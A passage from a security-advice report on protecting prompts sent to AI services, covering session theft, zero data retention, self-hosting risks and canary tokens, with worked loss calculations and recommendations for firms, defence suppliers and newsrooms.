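Most buyers of stolen access seem to want free use of the models. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes thieves who used up Claude customers' quotas. Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions, removed saved payment methods and refunded charges.

An intelligence service could buy the same infostealer logs to read the chats. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a market that lets buyers search by job, employer and type of access, and adds an AI-written profile of each victim. A buyer could look for people at a particular ministry without any hacking skill, so an amateur (OC1 on RAND's scale) could use this method. No public evidence shows a state buying AI accounts this way.

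Browser extensions can copy chats without a stolen login. Microsoft described malicious extensions that collected chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They had about 900,000 installs, and Microsoft saw activity from them at more than 20,000 organisations. Zero data retention at the vendor does not prevent this, because the extension reads the text in the user's browser.

After finding a stolen session, the customer should clean or replace the infected computer, end all open sessions and only then change the password. Changing the password alone may leave the thief logged in, and malware that is still running will steal the new password. Passkeys protect the login but not a session that someone copies afterwards. Newer browsers, including Chrome 145 on Windows, can tie a session to one device, but only if the website supports this.

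### A model of expected loss

For each class of data, a customer can multiply three numbers: the chance *p* that someone compromises the vendor in a given year, the chance *t* that the intruder takes and uses this customer's data, and the harm *h* if that happens. Adding the results gives the expected loss per year:

L = Σ (*p* × *t* × *h*)

The example below uses assumed numbers for a medium-sized engineering company, with *p* at 5 percent.

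| Data | Chance that the intruder takes and uses it | Harm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files | 10% | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Agent contexts with working keys | 30% | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Account records | 50% | $20,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | $25,500 |

If the company replaced its long-lived keys with ones that expire within an hour, the 30 percent might fall to 3 percent. The loss from agent contexts would drop to $1,500 and the total to $12,000.

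The customer can estimate *h* fairly well, since it knows what a lost contract or a week of repairs would cost. It also knows how much data it sends and can look up how long the vendor keeps it. The other two numbers are mostly guesses. No state theft of prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known, but this rules out only very high values of *p*. The three vendors have offered chatbots for a combined total of about 11 years. Even if every theft became public, a 24 percent yearly chance of theft at each vendor would still produce no known thefts over that time in 5 percent of cases (0.76¹¹).

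An error in *p* matters less for choosing between measures than for setting a budget. If *p* is really 0.5 percent, the total falls to $2,550, and if it is 20 percent, the total rises to $102,000. Short-lived keys cut the total by the same 53 percent in each case. The customer can also calculate a break-even point. A measure that costs $20,000 a year and prevents half of a $2 million harm pays for itself if *p* × *t* exceeds 2 percent, so the customer only has to judge whether *p* × *t* is above or below that figure.

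Stolen logins need a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some employee's AI login turns up in a log this year, a 1 percent chance that a buyer then searches that employee's chats for secrets, and $200,000 of harm if that happens. The expected loss is $1,200. Some evidence supports the 60 percent figure, at least for large companies, but the 1 percent figure is a guess.

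A low average yearly loss is a poor guide when a single exposure of the data could bankrupt a company or send someone to prison. It makes more sense to decide that such data must never reach the vendor.

### When zero data retention matters most

OpenAI keeps API prompts for up to 30 days by default. If a firm sends 2,000 prompts a day and an intruder has access to the vendor's systems for 90 days, the intruder can copy 60,000 stored prompts on arrival (30 × 2,000) and another 180,000 as they come in (90 × 2,000). Zero data retention removes only the 60,000 stored prompts, a quarter of the total.

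In general, it removes a share equal to *R* / (*R* + *D*), where *R* is the retention period and *D* is the dwell time, both in days.

| Dwell time | Share removed if the vendor kept 7 days | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 88% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 50% | 81% | 98% |
| 30 days | 19% | 50% | 92% |
| 90 days | 7% | 25% | 80% |
| 365 days | 2% | 8% | 50% |

The setting therefore helps most against a short break-in at a vendor that keeps a lot of data, and least against a state service that stays for a long time. In this example, it reduces the loss by 60,000 prompts however long the break-in lasts, but a longer break-in makes that a smaller share of the total.

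The calculation assumes an intruder who can read live requests, but many can't. Someone who finds an open database or a published key to a log store sees only what the vendor has written there. Under zero data retention, that would include nothing from this firm, so the setting would protect all 240,000 prompts. A firm that thinks the two kinds of intruder are equally likely could expect the setting to reduce the number of exposed prompts by about 63 percent on average.

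An agent may send the same source files with each request, so an intruder who gains access today can still find code from last month in today's prompts. Removing a quarter of an agent's prompts might therefore remove very little of the information.

Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years by default for companies that retrieve them through its Compliance API, according to its *API and data retention*. Companies can set a shorter period. Reducing it to 30 days would cut what an intruder with 90 days of access could read from about 2,280 days of work to 120, or by 95 percent. That is a much larger reduction than zero retention achieves in the example above, and it requires only a change of settings.

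Zero data retention also has gaps. At Anthropic, it does not cover the chat interface of the business plans, uploaded files, or batches of requests, which the company keeps for 29 days. It also does not cover tools that run code, including the newer versions of web search unless the customer changes a setting. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block these features, so a programmer who adds one to an application may start storing data without noticing.

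### Five ways to use a model

| Option | Main cost | What it mainly protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business service | A fee per user | Use of the text for training, usually | Anyone with a stolen login can read saved chats |
| Direct contract with zero retention | Negotiation, fewer features, limits on the newest models | Thefts and legal orders that come after the request | Intruders copy live prompts; staff use features outside the setting |
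| Protected inference | Fewer models, and someone has to check the servers' proofs | Most of the vendor's staff | Flaws in the sealed software, physical attacks |
| Government or isolated deployment | Approval, dedicated systems, slower updates | Many remote attackers | The host government can read the data; staff switch to easier tools |
| Self-hosted open model | Hardware, administrators, usually weaker models | The vendor, its suppliers and legal orders to them | The customer makes its own security mistakes |

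Self-hosting appeals to customers because prompts stay on their own machines, but the software that runs the model can still leak them. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted random markers in prompts to four open models and then searched for them. Prompts remained in memory after the model answered, and clearing the memory removed many but not all copies. Some applications also wrote prompts to disk unencrypted.

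The risk was greater when several users shared one server. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, a logged-in user could restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. The code that loads model files did much better, with no crashes in more than 12 million test runs on malformed files, although the tests may have missed a flaw.

Many owners also leave their servers open to the internet. On July 4, 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, another popular program. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that AI-related infrastructure visible from the internet grew by 63 percent in nine months. A reachable server doesn't necessarily leak prompts, but even an amateur can try to get them from it.

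A customer should therefore compare its own administrators with the vendor's rather than assume a local model is safer. If the customer has nobody to install updates promptly, moving the model in-house may raise *p* by more than it lowers the number of people with access.

### A small firm

Few intelligence services would care about the prompts of a 20-person firm that designs heating systems. The firm is most likely to lose data through a stolen login or a cheap reseller that keeps what it receives. Its best option is an ordinary business service bought directly from a large vendor, which would cost $7,200 a year at an assumed $30 per user per month.

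The firm should put all staff on that service, because it can't control personal accounts. Akamai found that nearly half of businesses' AI interactions went through personal accounts, where the employer can't see how long the vendor keeps the text or whether the vendor trains on it. The firm should also require passkeys, close the accounts of people who leave, and delete old chats.

Zero data retention is worth requesting if the firm builds its own software on an API, but it would do little for staff who use the normal chat window. Protected inference could make sense for the files of one demanding client. The firm would not normally be able to get a government deployment.

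Self-hosting a large model would cost the firm more than it would save. A server with eight top accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs someone to maintain it. If the worst plausible theft would cost the firm $500,000 and *p* is 5 percent, even perfect protection would save at most $25,000 a year on average. A small model on an existing workstation costs far less and may be enough for occasional confidential letters.

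All of this changes if the firm designs the ventilation for a military bunker. The client's enemies then have a reason to spy on the firm, and it should protect those drawings as a defence supplier would.

### A defence supplier

A company that makes missile parts has secrets that states want, and its government usually limits which cloud services it can use for them. US defence contracts generally require cloud services that hold controlled technical information to meet a federal security standard, and suppliers must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The company therefore can't put its missile drawings into an ordinary chat account, even if it calculates that the expected loss is small.

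The supplier would do best to divide its work by sensitivity. Classified material belongs on an isolated, government-approved system. Controlled but unclassified designs can go to a government version of a commercial model, though approval takes a long time and the models are often older. For ordinary business software and correspondence, a direct contract with zero data retention gives access to better models at a lower price.

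To use the newest Claude models, a company with zero retention at Anthropic can turn on 30-day storage for one workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep zero retention in the others. The company would then need to keep sensitive projects out of that workspace.

Dividing the work creates a new risk that staff will send prompts to the wrong service. Suppose the supplier sends 100 prompts a day about controlled designs, and staff mistakenly send one of them to the ordinary service. If that service keeps prompts for 30 days and an intruder has access for 90 days, 120 misplaced prompts would be exposed (30 already stored and 90 sent during the intrusion). Zero retention would lower the total to 90. Halving the error rate would lower it to 60, so training and automatic checks could reduce exposure more than a zero-retention contract.

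A self-hosted model is a reasonable choice for drawings if no approved service exists and the supplier already has a strong security team. But spies probably target the supplier's network, and the model would be on the same network as everything else they want. Some of the best open models are Chinese, which a defence ministry may not accept. Protected inference would prevent most of the vendor's employees from reading the text, but it would not by itself satisfy the government's rules.

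A supplier outside the United States has to consider who runs the government version, because drawings held in an American system would be subject to US law. A European missile company might accept that exposure for parts it already shares with the US military, but not for a design that competes with an American one.

### A newsroom with sources in a hostile state

The worst thing a newsroom could lose is the name of a source who could then be arrested or killed. Averages don't help it decide whether to take that risk. The newsroom should keep off hosted services anything that could identify the source, including the source's voice, travel dates, unusual job title and own phrases.

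A small open model on an offline laptop can transcribe or summarise this material. The four models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested took up between 2.8 and 9 gigabytes each, so they fit on an ordinary computer. One person should use the laptop at a time, with disk encryption on and chat history off, and shut it down afterwards to clear the memory. The output is lower quality, and a weak model may mistranslate a dialect or confuse two people with similar names, so a reporter who knows the language has to check the output. Police can also seize a laptop, which is one reason to delete the files when the story is finished.

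The newsroom can use an ordinary business service for public records, headlines and published articles. A direct contract with zero retention is better for unpublished drafts because it leaves less data that a court could later order disclosed or a thief could steal, although the provider still keeps the journalists' account records.

A newsroom might use protected inference for a leak of millions of documents, too many to process on a laptop. It should first remove the source's messages and any marks that show who copied the files. It should avoid a deployment run by any government, even a friendly one, because officials might read its reporting or order the operator to keep a copy.

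None of these choices protects a source who uses a chatbot to translate a message before sending it. The prompt is stored in the source's own account, possibly with a local company that must obey the hostile state. Reporters should warn sources about this at first contact, because a later warning cannot remove prompts the source has already sent.

### Keeping secrets out and making keys expire

The easiest protection for all three customers is to send the vendor less information. The trade official could replace the country with "Country A" and the tariff rates with letters, ask the model to improve the summary, and put the real values back afterwards. The vendor would still see the structure of the offer and the official's worries about it. The method also doesn't work when the model needs the real figures, for example to estimate the effect of a 15 percent tariff on steel imports.

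People forget such rules when they are busy. One study of 7 million workers found that 34.8 percent of the data they submitted to AI tools was sensitive (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*). *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93 percent rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data, though some of that rise presumably reflects more people using AI. Filters can stop obvious items such as card numbers, but they miss a negotiating plan written in ordinary words.

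Agents need stricter limits because nobody reads each prompt before the agent sends it. The customer can keep settings files outside the folders that an agent may open, and scan those folders for passwords before the agent starts. An agent that needs a database should get a key that opens only that database, expires within about an hour and is preferably read-only. Okta also recommends spending caps and limits on the internet addresses from which a key works. With these limits, a stolen key won't work the next day or from another network. As SOCRadar points out, a developer's stolen login is more dangerous when the developer's AI agent is connected to code repositories and cloud systems, so the customer should also remove unused connections.

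### Planting canary tokens

A customer can repeat on a small scale what Moore's team did and plant fake keys in its own prompts, with different keys for each vendor.

If an intruder copies a tenth of the customer's prompts and tries half of the keys found, each planted key has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm. Twenty keys would give a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 60 keys would give a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the intruder treats each key separately and is willing to try some, but a careful spy would not try any.

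Raz and colleagues tested a different kind of token for documents, a code hidden in the text through invisible characters, lookalike letters or word choice. The AI vendor checks for the code before the model reads the document. The codes survived ordinary copying and clean-up in every test. In documents written as bait, 97 percent also survived deliberate attempts to remove them. If a thief uploaded a ministry's stolen file to a participating vendor, the vendor could block it and the ministry would learn of the theft. But the method needs the vendor's cooperation, and an intelligence service could avoid it by sorting the files with an open model on its own computers.

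### Questions for a vendor

A customer learns more from specific questions than from asking whether a service is secure.

- Which companies can read our prompts between our network and the model, and may any of them pass the prompts on?
- Which features that we use store data despite zero retention, and for how long do you keep flagged text?
- Does your access log cover engineers, servers and backups as well as reviewers, and can we have the entries about our data?
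- How long do you keep security logs?
- How soon will you tell us about a break-in at one of your suppliers, before or after you know whose data is involved?
- Will you challenge a government order for our data, and tell us about it when the law allows?

The customer should ask the vendor to put its important answers in the contract, and should test what it can, such as whether deleted files disappear and whether a former employee's session still works. A small firm will rarely get special terms, but it can compare vendors' published answers and leave any vendor that will not say who runs the model.

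### Official guidance for government staff

Governments have mostly told their staff what they may enter into public AI tools. In guidance issued in 2023, the British government told civil servants not to enter anything classified or sensitive, or anything that revealed the government's intentions. The last rule suits chatbots especially well, because an official can reveal an intention through a question alone. Canada's Treasury Board tells staff not to put sensitive or personal information into tools that the government does not manage.

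Australia's Digital Transformation Agency was more permissive in 2025, allowing staff to use public AI tools for information marked OFFICIAL, which covers most routine government work, but not for anything more sensitive. This may be safer than a ban that drives people to personal accounts. The risk is that individually harmless documents can reveal a sensitive plan when someone reads them together.

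In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use contracts that forbid vendors from training public or commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. This protects against secrets resurfacing in a model's answers, but a vendor can comply and still store the prompts, so an agency worried about spies also needs to negotiate how long the vendor keeps them and who can see them.

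Written rules do not always change behaviour. Raz and colleagues cite reports of senior officials who uploaded marked government documents to public versions of ChatGPT. The best remedy is probably an approved tool that works well, because people then have less reason to use unapproved ones.

Swiss data protection commissioners set a stricter test in November 2025. Their association, privatim, said in a resolution on cloud services that public bodies should generally use large international providers for especially sensitive personal data only if they encrypt the data themselves and the provider cannot get the key. A ministry can meet that test for stored files but not for prompts to an ordinary AI service. If the trade ministry applied the same test to its tariff offer, the official would have to use a model on the ministry's own machines or write the summary without AI.
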